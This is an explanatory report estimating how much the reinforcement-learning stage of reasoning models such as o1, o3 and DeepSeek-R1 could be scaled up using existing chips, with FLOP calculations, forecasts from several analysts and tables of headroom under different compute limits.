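# Moving pretraining compute to reinforcement learning: how large was the compute overhang?

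## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and the meaning of a compute overhang

A large language model is a program that produces text one fragment at a time. Companies train these models in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of a very large body of mostly human-written text. Of the several later stages, reinforcement learning (RL) has drawn the most attention since 2024. In RL, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

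Both stages run on specialised chips, and for years pretraining took nearly all of the computation. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model whose skill at mathematics and programming came largely from RL. Developers were still using little compute for RL then, but they already had clusters of chips for far larger pretraining runs. Some people in the field concluded that companies could scale up RL training by a factor of ten, a hundred or more almost at once, without waiting for new chips. Such a reserve is called a compute overhang. Its size matters because growth in AI training is normally limited by how fast companies can buy and install hardware, and an overhang would let them exceed that limit for a while.

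### One problem, two kinds of training

One school problem is to count the positive whole numbers that divide 360 exactly. Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, a divisor can contain zero to three 2s, zero to two 3s, and zero or one 5. That gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 divisors.

Suppose a web page with this problem and its solution is part of the pretraining text. Software first cuts the page into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the page up to some point, say "4 × 3 × 2 =", and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The page continues with "24". If the model gave "24" a probability of 5%, the software adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the probability would be a little higher next time. It does this for every token on the page. The procedure doesn't check the mathematics, so if the page had said 25, the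 same kind of adjustment would have made the model more likely to output 25. The model produced by this stage is called the base model.

In the RL stage the model receives only the question and writes a whole attempt, which may include thousands of tokens of working (a "chain of thought") before the final answer. It might factorise 360 correctly but leave out the divisors that contain no 2s, and arrive at 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. Later in the same attempt it might write that this count omits odd divisors such as 3 and 5, and correct the answer to 24. One complete attempt is called a rollout. A grader compares the final answer with a stored one and returns a score, in the simplest case 1 or 0. In a common version of the method, the model makes several rollouts per question. If three out of eight end in 24, the software makes the token choices in those three more likely and those in the other five less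 likely.

In reinforcement learning, the model gets one score for thousands of tokens it wrote itself, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction at every token of text written by others. The score carries much less information, but it depends on whether the answer is correct, and training on it reinforces whatever reasoning led to a correct one. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that o1 had learned in this way to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change its approach when the current one was failing.

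The question, the stored answer and the grader together make up an environment, which is what RL needs to run and score a task. This one is about as simple as environments get, while a programming task may need a simulated computer, existing code and a set of tests.

Before 2024, chat models had already gone through reinforcement learning (RL) from human feedback, where the score reflects which answers people prefer. The Decoder, in *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*, contrasted this with the well-defined goals of OpenAI's "o" models and compared those goals to winning a game of Go. Mathematics and programming suit training toward well-defined goals because a grader can check the answers. Below, RL means the stage in which a language model learns from scored attempts at tasks, and RL compute means all the computation used in that stage, both to generate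 rollouts and to update the model.

Post-training covers everything after pretraining. Besides RL, it includes supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen examples, again by predicting the next token. The boundary between RL and supervised fine-tuning makes RL compute hard to count. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the computation behind AI models, pointed out that Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra both imitated solutions written by other reasoning models before their own RL began. Their RL stages could be small partly because both models had already learned from models that other developers had trained with RL.

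### Counting the arithmetic

Researchers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOPs. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten and compare them in orders of magnitude. One order of magnitude is a factor of 10, so three are a factor of 1,000.

A simple rule gives the total for a training run:

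training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens

The 6 is the sum of two parts. To make a prediction, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which is 2 FLOP. The software then works backward through the calculation to find which way to adjust each parameter. This takes about twice as much compute, which adds 4 FLOP. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, the rule includes only the parameters in use.

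Epoch AI applied the rule to the RL stage of Phi-4-reasoning, which has 14 billion parameters. Microsoft ran 90 rounds of training with 64 problems per round and 8 rollouts per problem, for a total of 46,080 rollouts. Epoch AI made a rough estimate of 10,000 tokens per rollout by reading the middle of a chart, for a total of about 460 million tokens. The rule then gives 6 × 14 billion × 460 million ≈ 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

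The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token fits pretraining better than RL, because it covers learning from a rollout but not generating it, which takes about 2 more. Using 8 instead gives about 5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the RL stage of Phi-4-reasoning. Epoch AI puts the pretraining of Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which corresponds to about 16 trillion tokens by the 6 FLOP rule. This pretraining run used about a million times as much compute as the RL stage of Phi-4-reasoning, so an error of a third in the RL estimate hardly matters.

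Developers sometimes publish chip time and leave the FLOP to others. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour (GPU stands for graphics processing unit, after the chips' original purpose). Converting it takes the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, the share of that peak which the work actually achieves. Nvidia reported that the RL stage of Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 hours on its H100 chip. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on numbers stored in 16 bits. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilisation:

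140,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP

The last two factors are uncertain. Large training runs usually reach 30 to 40% utilization, but Epoch AI warned that RL might differ. The chip also runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which Nvidia used to generate the rollouts. The result is accurate to within a factor of about two, which is enough to compare quantities that differ by orders of magnitude.

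Nvidia had developed this model from Llama 3.1 405B, whose pretraining used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The RL stage used 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so the RL ratio, which is a model's RL compute divided by its pretraining compute, was about 0.4%. Nvidia could have made the RL stage about 270 times larger before it matched the pretraining run. This factor is called headroom, and it always depends on the limit chosen, which here is the compute used to pretrain Llama.

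### Why developers began to scale RL

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 and published results for the finished o1 the same day. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for top US high-school mathematicians, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average and o1 solved 74%. OpenAI also reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily both with more RL compute and with more time spent thinking about each question.

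A finished model gives better answers when it thinks longer, generating more tokens per question. This is called inference scaling. Without any further training of o1, taking the most common answer from 64 attempts raised its AIME score to 83%, and picking from 1,000 attempts with a learned scoring function raised it to 93%. RL and inference scaling became more attractive at the same time, but they make different demands on a company's chips, because it runs RL once per model and inference every time somebody asks a question.

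OpenAI announced the successor, o3, in December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its release post that it had increased both training compute and inference-time reasoning by another order of magnitude and still saw clear gains. Epoch AI thinks the training figure almost certainly refers to RL compute alone.

This trend excited people because pretraining had followed a similar one. For years, pretraining had improved along a fairly regular curve, with each tenfold increase in compute bringing a further step in ability, and companies had based their spending plans on that curve. OpenAI now said that RL showed the same "more compute = better performance" trend. It had also said of o1 that the constraints on scaling RL "differ substantially" from those on pretraining, which left open the possibility that RL could keep growing where pretraining was hard to scale further.

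RL also seemed to need little compute for what it achieved. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI estimated how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match the reasoning models. It fitted a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the ratio was about 9. The actual increase in training compute was probably below 20%.

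That comparison somewhat overstates the effect of RL, because o1 also writes much longer answers than GPT-4o. Epoch AI tried to separate the effects of training and longer thinking using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that can run with or without extended thinking, and found that they contributed about equally. It called all these estimates highly uncertain. About a tenth of the benchmarks it examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, and the gains were largest in fields such as mathematics, where answers are easy to check. But even if only half of the gain came from RL training, a result like this would make a developer want to spend more on RL.

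Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that companies had mainly scaled pretrained models from 2020 to 2023, and that spending on the new reinforcement learning (RL) stage was still small "for all players". He knew what Anthropic spent but was guessing about its competitors. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), from the research institute RAND, similarly described RL as an additional paradigm, early in its scaling curve, that might advance in parallel with pretraining.

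### From spare hardware to busy hardware

The term "overhang" predates reasoning models and originally referred to a different worry. The entry *Computing Overhang* on the forum LessWrong, which existed by October 2012, defines it as a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. The entry cites a 2012 chapter by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon on the prospect of an "intelligence explosion". Muehlhauser and the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained the idea more fully in *Why we need friendly AI* (2014). In their scenario, chips keep getting cheaper while the software for general intelligence proves very hard to write. When somebody finally writes it, there will already be plenty of cheap hardware to run it on, and copies of the new AI could soon outnumber people.

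Bostrom also discussed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), to help explain how a machine of human-level ability might improve very fast. Members of a LessWrong reading group on the book were sceptical in the discussion *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*. One asked why developers would not already be using a lot of hardware if it was cheap and useful. Another replied that the ability to use the hardware might jump suddenly, but conceded that someone would then have to explain the jump.

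This is a good objection to overhangs in general, but it has a fairly good answer in the case of RL, because chips can be fully occupied and still leave room for a better method. Developers were using their hardware on pretraining because that was the method they knew worked. The sudden change was the discovery that RL on chains of thought worked too. The old LessWrong entry described something similar. It said that large projects at the time, such as chess programs, could fill any amount of hardware by searching deeper, but that this was probably not the best use of it.

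By 2018, the definition of an overhang could include hardware diverted from other uses. In *Hardware overhang* (2018), AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, describes hardware that people can divert to powerful AI systems as soon as the software exists. The main concern was still running finished systems in large numbers, whereas the later debate about RL concerns training them. In the LessWrong post *Taboo compute overhang*, the author complained that researchers were using the term in several incompatible ways. He or she preferred that people define it each time or drop it, but suggested, as the best candidate definition, that an overhang exists "to the extent that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up". The author added in the comments that forecasters should look at how much hardware a company uses and how much it could use if it wanted, rather than at the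 global supply. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses a similar definition to ask whether a policy that held training compute down would lead to a rapid catch-up once it ended.

In this report, a compute overhang is existing computing power that a new method could use immediately. Whether chips count as part of the overhang depends on what they are being used for when the method becomes available.

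Idle chips are the easiest to put to use, because they have nothing else to run and using them costs little more than the electricity. An AI company rarely has many of them. Amodei wrote in the same essay that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and its American competitors all owned many more chips than they had used to train their best-known models, but that the extra chips were busy with research and with larger models not yet ready for release. By spring 2026 chips were scarce enough for users to notice. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* describes subscribers to Anthropic's Claude who were exhausting a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes.

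Chips used for something less productive also form an overhang, but redirecting them means giving up the work they were doing. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (Newman, 2026) gives an example from before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, when manufacturers were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mostly for video games. The same kind of chip could train language models.

Newman also counts the ability of chip factories to switch to new designs as part of the untapped potential. That is too broad for this report, because chips that haven't been built can't be used yet. A company has to order them, find power for them and wait. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that the wait grows with each tenfold increase in scale. More RL on chips that still have to be built is ordinary growth, however fast it happens.

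After o1, the compute overhang for RL consisted of chips that were already in use for pretraining, experiments and customer services. It was unclear how much of that work a company would give up for more RL. Once a company has moved all the chips it is willing to move, RL can grow no faster than the company's total computing power, apart from gains in efficiency.

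## The argument for a sudden scale-up, and how to calculate the headroom

RL was using so few chips after o1 that a small transfer from other work would multiply its compute several times over. The argument for a sudden scale-up starts from there. In full, it has four premises:

1. RL takes up a small share of the compute that goes into training a model.
2. A company can switch chips to RL quickly.
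3. More RL compute produces a more capable model.
4. Nothing else that RL needs, such as training tasks, runs short before the chips do.

If all four are true, companies can increase RL compute by orders of magnitude before they finish any new clusters, and their models should improve unusually fast while they do so.

Each premise can hold to a greater or lesser degree. A company with enough chips for a hundredfold increase but enough tasks for only a tenfold one can scale up only tenfold. The small starting share therefore sets an upper bound on the scale-up, and the other premises determine how close a company can come to it. The calculations below find this bound, assuming that a chip is equally productive in either kind of training. This somewhat favors RL, which usually gets less computation out of each chip.

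In early 2025, the evidence that more RL compute helps was encouraging but limited. Josh You of Epoch AI, who examined the prospects for scaling in May 2025, knew of no rigorous research on how performance grows with RL compute. He relied on OpenAI's curves for o1 and o3, and on a similar curve in DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model, R1. These curves suggested the same steady gains as in pretraining, at least on mathematics and coding.

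### What people expected in early 2025

Amodei made a version of this argument in his January 2025 essay. He wrote that spending $1 million on RL instead of $0.1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working fast to raise spending to hundreds of millions and then billions. He called this a "crossover point", where a powerful method is at the start of its scaling curve and can bring big gains quickly. He concluded that, for a while, several companies could build good reasoning models if they each started from a strong pretrained model. Amodei expected that to end soon, as everyone moved further up the curve.

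He was defending American export controls on chips, a week after DeepSeek released R1, which had results similar to o1's. If RL was cheap only because it was new, then R1 was no evidence that chips had stopped mattering. The argument suited his purpose, but the people discussed below who had no stake in export controls reasoned in much the same way.

Going from $1 million to $100 million is a 100-fold increase, and going to $1 billion is a 1,000-fold increase. Josh You wasn't sure whether Amodei's smaller sums referred to real models or were just examples, but he converted the larger ones into FLOP using DeepSeek-V3, the base model of R1. Its pretraining took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would have cost around $6 million at ordinary cloud prices. At that rate, a few hundred million dollars buys about 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training runs of the time. Companies could reach the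 "hundreds of millions" by moving chips they already had, but not the "billions", because no company had yet done a training run of that size. Amodei's forecast therefore combined an overhang with ordinary growth in spending, which he also expected to continue.

You's conclusion was more cautious. The largest training runs used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and two models, R1 and Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, had already used more than 10²³ FLOP for RL alone. o1 and especially o3 might have used more. This left less than three orders of magnitude of headroom, so he expected a fast scale-up lasting perhaps a year. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as training compute in general, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow too. He thought it very likely that models could exceed o3 in both scale and ability, partly because the OpenAI researchers who could see the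 next models were so confident.

*What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), released the same month by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used the phrase "available compute overhang for RL". Its guess was that AI companies could use the chips they already owned or rented to run about 30 times as much RL as o3 had used. If each generation used ten times as much RL as the last, this would be enough for a hypothetical "o4.5". The post predicted that RL would catch up with the available compute "pretty soon", and suggested that a shortage of environments was holding it back at the time.

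Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, also described an overhang, but a broader one. A summary of an interview with him, Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, quotes him as saying that reasoning has an "overhang of compute, data, and algorithmic efficiency improvements". On this view, models could keep improving fast after the spare compute had run out. You himself thought it possible that better data and algorithms, rather than compute, had caused most of the progress so far.

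In June 2025 the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis still described spending on RL as generally small next to pretraining. None of these people had access to every company's figures. They agreed on the direction and that spare compute was limited, but their estimates of how much there was differed by a factor of ten or more. Much of that disagreement arose because they measured the headroom against different limits.

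### What a larger RL stage costs

Let P be the compute used to pretrain a model and r its RL ratio. The RL stage then uses rP, and training uses (1 + r)P in total. If the company makes the RL stage k times larger and leaves pretraining alone, the total becomes (1 + kr)P. Total training compute therefore rises by a factor of

(1 + kr) / (1 + r)

| RL ratio before the increase | Total after 10 times as much RL | Total after 100 times as much RL |
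|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.01 times | 1.10 times |
| 0.01 | 1.09 times | 1.98 times |
| 0.1 | 1.82 times | 10 times |
| 1 | 5.5 times | 50.5 times |

When RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a company can scale RL up tenfold and raise the total training cost by only 9%. When RL already uses as much compute as pretraining, the same tenfold increase multiplies the total cost by 5.5. As RL's share grows further, that multiple approaches ten.

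In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord applied this reasoning to OpenAI. If o1's total training compute was 1.01 times its pretraining compute and o3's was 1.1 times, then OpenAI increased RL tenfold for about 10% more training compute. Ord considers that well worth it for the company, even though he thinks RL brings rather little improvement per unit of compute. He estimated that by November 2025 companies had scaled up RL by a factor of about a million, and that this had at most doubled the total cost of training. The formula gives the same result if RL compute started at a millionth of pretraining compute and grew to equal it.

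The next factor of a million, however, would multiply the total by about 500,000, according to the formula. Ord rounds this to a million and says it would require replacing every chip in the data centre that trained xAI's Grok 4 with five new data centres of the same size, and then using five years' worth of the world's electricity. Either number is out of reach, so the rounding hardly matters.

The first factor of a million is more questionable. Ord doesn't show how he arrived at it, and the chart he relies on covers only a factor of 10,000. Three of those four orders of magnitude lie within the development of o1, starting from a version with very little RL that already solved about a quarter of the AIME problems. The fourth is the step from o1 to o3. In early 2025, any estimate of how much further RL could scale had to start from o1 or o3, and most of the million had been used by then.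 If a model's RL compute is a fraction r of its pretraining compute, RL can grow by a factor of 1/r before the two are equal. At 1%, this headroom is a factor of 100.

Nobody outside OpenAI knew the value of r for o3, and estimates varied widely. Ord wrote that o3's RL stage was commonly believed to have used much less compute than pretraining, which used roughly 10²⁵ FLOP. Redwood Research guessed that the RL stage had used about as much chip time as GPT-4's pretraining, a measure that accounts for RL's lower efficiency. The difference in units explains part of the gap. The rest matters because another tenfold increase in RL compute would multiply total training compute by 1.8 if r was 0.1, but by 5.5 if r was 1.

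Ord expected "another jump or two" from scaling RL by a further 10 or 100 times beyond GPT-5, and thought that RL could not be scaled further without a large increase in total training compute. The table suggests that even this estimate is generous. He believed that OpenAI's RL compute was probably not far below its pretraining compute by then. If RL starts at 0.1 times pretraining compute, a hundredfold increase in RL multiplies total training compute by ten, which is small only compared with the increases that further scaling would require.

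### Using a finished base model or giving up the next one

The formula includes pretraining compute in the total, but a company that already has a good base model can run a larger RL stage on it and needs new compute only for the RL. Suppose pretraining took 100 units of compute and the company then trains three generations of reasoning models on that base model, with RL stages of 1, 10 and 100 units. It uses 211 units in all. If it had pretrained a new base model of the same size for each generation, it would have used 411.

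OpenAI seems to have worked roughly this way. In a later issue, SemiAnalysis claimed that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base model, and that post-training and RL alone had driven OpenAI's gains for 18 months. Redwood Research thought o3 was probably built on GPT-4.1 instead, but said GPT-4.1 wasn't much better than GPT-4o. OpenAI hasn't confirmed either account, but in both it improved its models greatly without a much larger pretraining run.

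A finished base model makes the early steps cheap. By the time the RL stage uses 100 units, however, it occupies as many chips as pretraining did, and the company could have used them to pretrain a better base model. With a fixed budget, the trade looks like this:

| RL's share of the budget | RL compute compared with the start | Pretraining compute compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 |
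| 10% | 10 times | 0.91 times |
| 50% | 50 times | 0.51 times |
| 90% | 90 times | 0.10 times |

Raising RL from 1% to 10% of the budget gives ten times as much RL and takes away only about a tenth of pretraining. Raising it to 50% gives fifty times as much RL and halves pretraining. Since the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, halving pretraining compute sets it back by only about six months. Going from 50% to 90% is a much worse trade, because RL less than doubles while pretraining falls by a factor of five. Reallocation can't increase RL by more than a factor of 100, because at that point RL uses the whole budget.

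A company can also make this trade by choosing a smaller base model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI did so with GPT-5. Until late 2024, most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In the article's rough example, the new reasoning methods let a model with $20 million of pretraining perform as well as one with $200 million, with $2 million of post-training in each case.

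In this example the ratio of post-training to pretraining rises from 0.01 to 0.1, although spending on post-training stays the same. A high ratio can therefore reflect a small base model rather than a large RL stage. Multiplying post-training by ten costs another $18 million in both cases, which raises the larger model's total cost by 9% and the smaller one's by 82%.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself, or spent as much on post-training as GPT-4.5 had cost in total. Epoch AI thinks it did neither because each would have taken too many experiments, too much data and too much time in a competitive market. If this is right, OpenAI had the chips for a larger RL stage in 2025 but couldn't yet make good use of them.

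### How soon RL would catch up

You's forecast of a scale-up lasting about a year follows from two growth rates. RL compute had grown tenfold from o1 to o3, which OpenAI released four months apart, while the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. If both rates continue, RL compute will catch up with the largest runs and can then grow only as fast as they do.

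It is easiest to work in orders of magnitude. Growing tenfold every four months means gaining 0.25 orders of magnitude a month. Growing fourfold a year means gaining about 0.05 a month, because the base-10 logarithm of 4 is 0.60 and a year has twelve months. RL therefore closes the gap by 0.20 orders of magnitude a month. If it starts at a hundredth of the largest run, it has two orders of magnitude to make up, which takes ten months. For an initial gap G, and RL growing tenfold every T months, the time in months is

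log₁₀ G / (1/T − 0.05)

You considered anything from three to five months plausible for a tenfold increase:

| Initial gap | Tenfold every 3 months | Tenfold every 4 months | Tenfold every 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 months | 5 months | 6.7 months |
| 100 | 7.1 months | 10 months | 13.3 months |
| 1,000 | 10.6 months | 15 months | 20 months |

The size of the initial gap makes little difference to the forecast. At the middle rate, a gap ten times larger takes only about five more months to close, so even a large error in the estimate of o3's compute would have moved the date by only a few months. If the best RL stages of May 2025 were no larger than R1's, which Epoch AI estimated at 6 × 10²³ FLOP, a 10²⁶ FLOP run was about 170 times larger. RL would then have caught up 8 to 15 months later, between January and August 2026. o3 probably used more RL compute than R1, which would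 make the date earlier.

In the ten-month case, RL compute grows by a factor of about 320. The overhang accounts for a factor of 100, and growth in the largest runs, which would have happened anyway, accounts for a further 3.2.

The growth rate of RL matters far more than the gap, but the evidence for that rate was weak. It came from a single step between two models of one company, and release dates are a poor guide to when the training took place. If RL had grown tenfold in a year, which is still very fast, it would have needed five years to close a hundredfold gap. Progress would then have been only somewhat faster than usual, with no noticeable jump. Forecasting a sudden scale-up therefore required believing that companies could repeat the step from o1 to o3 two or three times in a row at the same speed.

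Josh You saw two possible obstacles to this. There might not be enough difficult problems of the right kind, and companies might have to run so many experiments for each training run that the run itself would be a small part of the cost. By September 2025, Epoch AI thought that tripling post-training would soon mean tripling the whole training budget, and that companies couldn't keep up the current rate for much more than a year.

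After RL has caught up, its compute would grow fourfold a year, so the next factor of ten would take about 20 months instead of four. This is the slowdown Josh You had in mind, though RL compute would still be growing faster than most things in the economy ever do.

### Which chips count towards the headroom

Toby Ord measured RL compute against the same model's pretraining compute, Josh You measured it against the largest training run, and Redwood Research measured it against the compute companies had at the time. These limits differ by orders of magnitude. OpenAI is the best example for comparing them because more is known about its spending than its competitors'.

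The lowest limit on RL compute is the amount used to pretrain the same model. Once RL reaches that level, a further increase is no longer a minor part of the total training cost. The limit isn't physical, so a company can still spend more on RL than on pretraining.

OpenAI's largest training run, GPT-4.5, used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4o, based on figures Epoch AI produced when estimating what OpenAI spent on training in 2024. Epoch AI put GPT-4o at 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and estimated that GPT-4.5 occupied between 40,000 and 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. At 30% utilisation, this comes to between 0.9 and 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The tenfold figure compares the midpoints of the two ranges. OpenAI was willing to commit this much compute to a single model, so it seems a realistic limit for RL as well.

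OpenAI's research budget was about ten times larger again. According to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and only 9.6% of it went into final training runs for released models. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, basic research, synthetic training data and models that OpenAI never released.

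The $5 billion is partly a guess. It comes from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for one year's share of research compute that OpenAI was writing off over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes $2 billion of research compute. If the period was four years, the total rises from $5 billion to $7 billion and the share spent on final runs falls further.

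Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, show a similar pattern. Both published their research spending when they went public in January 2026, and Denain and Wu estimate that final runs accounted for 22.6% of it at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. They warn that these are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Final runs account for a larger share of FLOP because experiments waste more chip time on failed jobs and waiting. But spending is the better measure of headroom, because a chip moved from experiments to a training run will be used as efficiently as the others in that run, however inefficiently the experiments used it.

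OpenAI could also have moved chips from serving customers to research. It spent $1.8 billion on these chips in 2024, so taking all of them would have added about a third to the research budget, but it would also have ended OpenAI's business. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Research compute still grew, because OpenAI's total computing power roughly quadrupled during the year.

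The rest of the world's AI compute belongs to companies other than OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, weighted by their power, and a smaller share the year before. The world therefore had at least seven to ten times as much AI compute as OpenAI used.

The following table combines these limits for a model like o1, built on a base model the size of GPT-4o, with an RL ratio of 1%. The figures are rounded to roughly the nearest order of magnitude.

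| Limit on RL compute | Size compared with the model's pretraining | Headroom for RL | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own pretraining | 1 | 100 | Very little at first |
| The largest training run | 10 | 1,000 | Its next large pretraining run |
| A year of research compute | 100 | 10,000 | All experiments and other models |
| Research and customer service | 140 | 14,000 | Its products as well |
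| All AI chips in the world | 1,000 or more | 100,000 or more | Not its own to give up |

The starting ratio of 1% is at the low end. For its spending estimate, Epoch AI assumed that the RL stages of OpenAI's reasoning models had used 1 to 30% as much compute as their base models. At 30%, every figure in the headroom column shrinks by a factor of 30, and the largest training run allows about a 33-fold increase instead of a 1,000-fold one. The uncertainty about the starting ratio is therefore larger than the difference between any two neighbouring limits.

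The research budget also covers a whole year, while a training run lasts a few months. A company that gave every research chip to RL for four months would get a third of the figure in the table. It would also have to stop the experiments it uses to choose tasks and methods for the run. These limits make the 10,000 figure unrealistic, and Redwood Research's estimate of 30 times o3 looks much more plausible. If o3's RL stage was about as large as a GPT-4-sized pretraining run, 30 times that would be about three times the largest training run and would still leave most of the research budget for other work.

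A company can rent chips that belong to others without waiting for anyone to build a new data centre. Epoch AI's latest estimates for the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents, are 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, formerly xAI. These add up to about 6.1 million. The world had between 12 and 16 million in operation, depending on how long buyers take to install new chips, so others had about half or more. Much of that compute runs recommendation systems, image and video generators, and models from smaller developers.

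OpenAI and Anthropic could absorb some of this by outbidding the present users, but not immediately. In an example from Epoch AI, the two companies start with 20% of the world's AI compute and grow a third faster than the total, so they need two and a half years to double their share and about five to reach 80%. A single deal can add compute faster. In spring 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 alone equals a quarter of the compute Anthropic was using a few months earlier. Anthropic didn't have to wait for construction, but xAI lost as much compute as Anthropic gained.

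## Reported RL compute from o1 to the models of 2026

The headroom for RL depends on how much compute the RL stage already used, and few developers have published that figure. OpenAI compared the RL compute of two of its models without giving a total for either. DeepSeek and Nvidia published chip hours, xAI showed a chart, and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, published ratios. Outside estimates exist for some of the missing figures.

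### OpenAI's o3 chart

OpenAI showed the chart in its livestream about o3. It plots AIME scores against training compute for several versions of o1 and for o3. The compute axis spans four orders of magnitude, and the presenters didn't explain what it measures.

The axis runs from the earliest version of o1 to o3 and spans four orders of magnitude. Three of those came during the development of o1, and the step from o1 to o3 was tenfold.

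The early points may simply be o1 partway through its RL stage. Any training run covers a wide range on a logarithmic axis. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, for 10,400 steps. A chart from its tenth step to its last would also span three orders of magnitude, although the run took only about eight days.

Josh You of Epoch AI gave two reasons to think that the axis shows RL compute rather than total training compute. First, the earliest version of o1 solved about 25% of the AIME problems, while GPT-4o solved 12% after a full pretraining run. A model trained with a ten-thousandth of o3's total compute could hardly have solved twice as many as GPT-4o. Second, if the axis showed total compute, OpenAI would have had to train many versions of o1 with most of their pretraining missing, which would be a strange way to develop a product.

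We still don't know how OpenAI counts RL compute. The tenfold increase is informative if OpenAI counted both models the same way, but nobody can convert it to FLOP without a figure for one of them.

### DeepSeek-R1, recalculated from chip hours

The closest public comparison for o1 is DeepSeek-R1. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems and a late version of o1 solved 79.2%. The two models may still have used different amounts of compute. o1 costs much more to run, which suggests a larger model, and a larger model needs more compute for every token of RL. DeepSeek may also have trained more efficiently because it had fewer chips. Or OpenAI may have been more efficient, since it had reportedly worked on reasoning models since 2023.

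Ege Erdil estimated in Epoch AI's newsletter that R1's RL training took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. This would have cost about $1 million and required about 2 trillion generated tokens. R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, so at 8 FLOP per parameter the calculation is

8 × 37 billion × 2 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP

This matches Erdil's figure, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the token count. His estimate was about 20% of the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, R1's base model.

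DeepSeek released its own numbers in September 2025, when the journal Nature published a peer-reviewed account of R1 by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. According to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*, the company had never before given a training cost for R1. The preprint of the same work, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), breaks the cost down:

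| Part of the work | H800 chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training of R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training of R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips but the same speed on 16-bit numbers. At the 30% utilisation that Epoch AI assumed for Nvidia's model, the total is

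147,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP

That is about a quarter of Erdil's estimate. Assuming higher utilisation can't close the gap, because even at 100% of their 16-bit speed the chips would have performed only 5.3 × 10²³ operations in those hours. The chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but even then they would have needed 57% utilisation to reach 6 × 10²³, far above what large training runs usually achieve.

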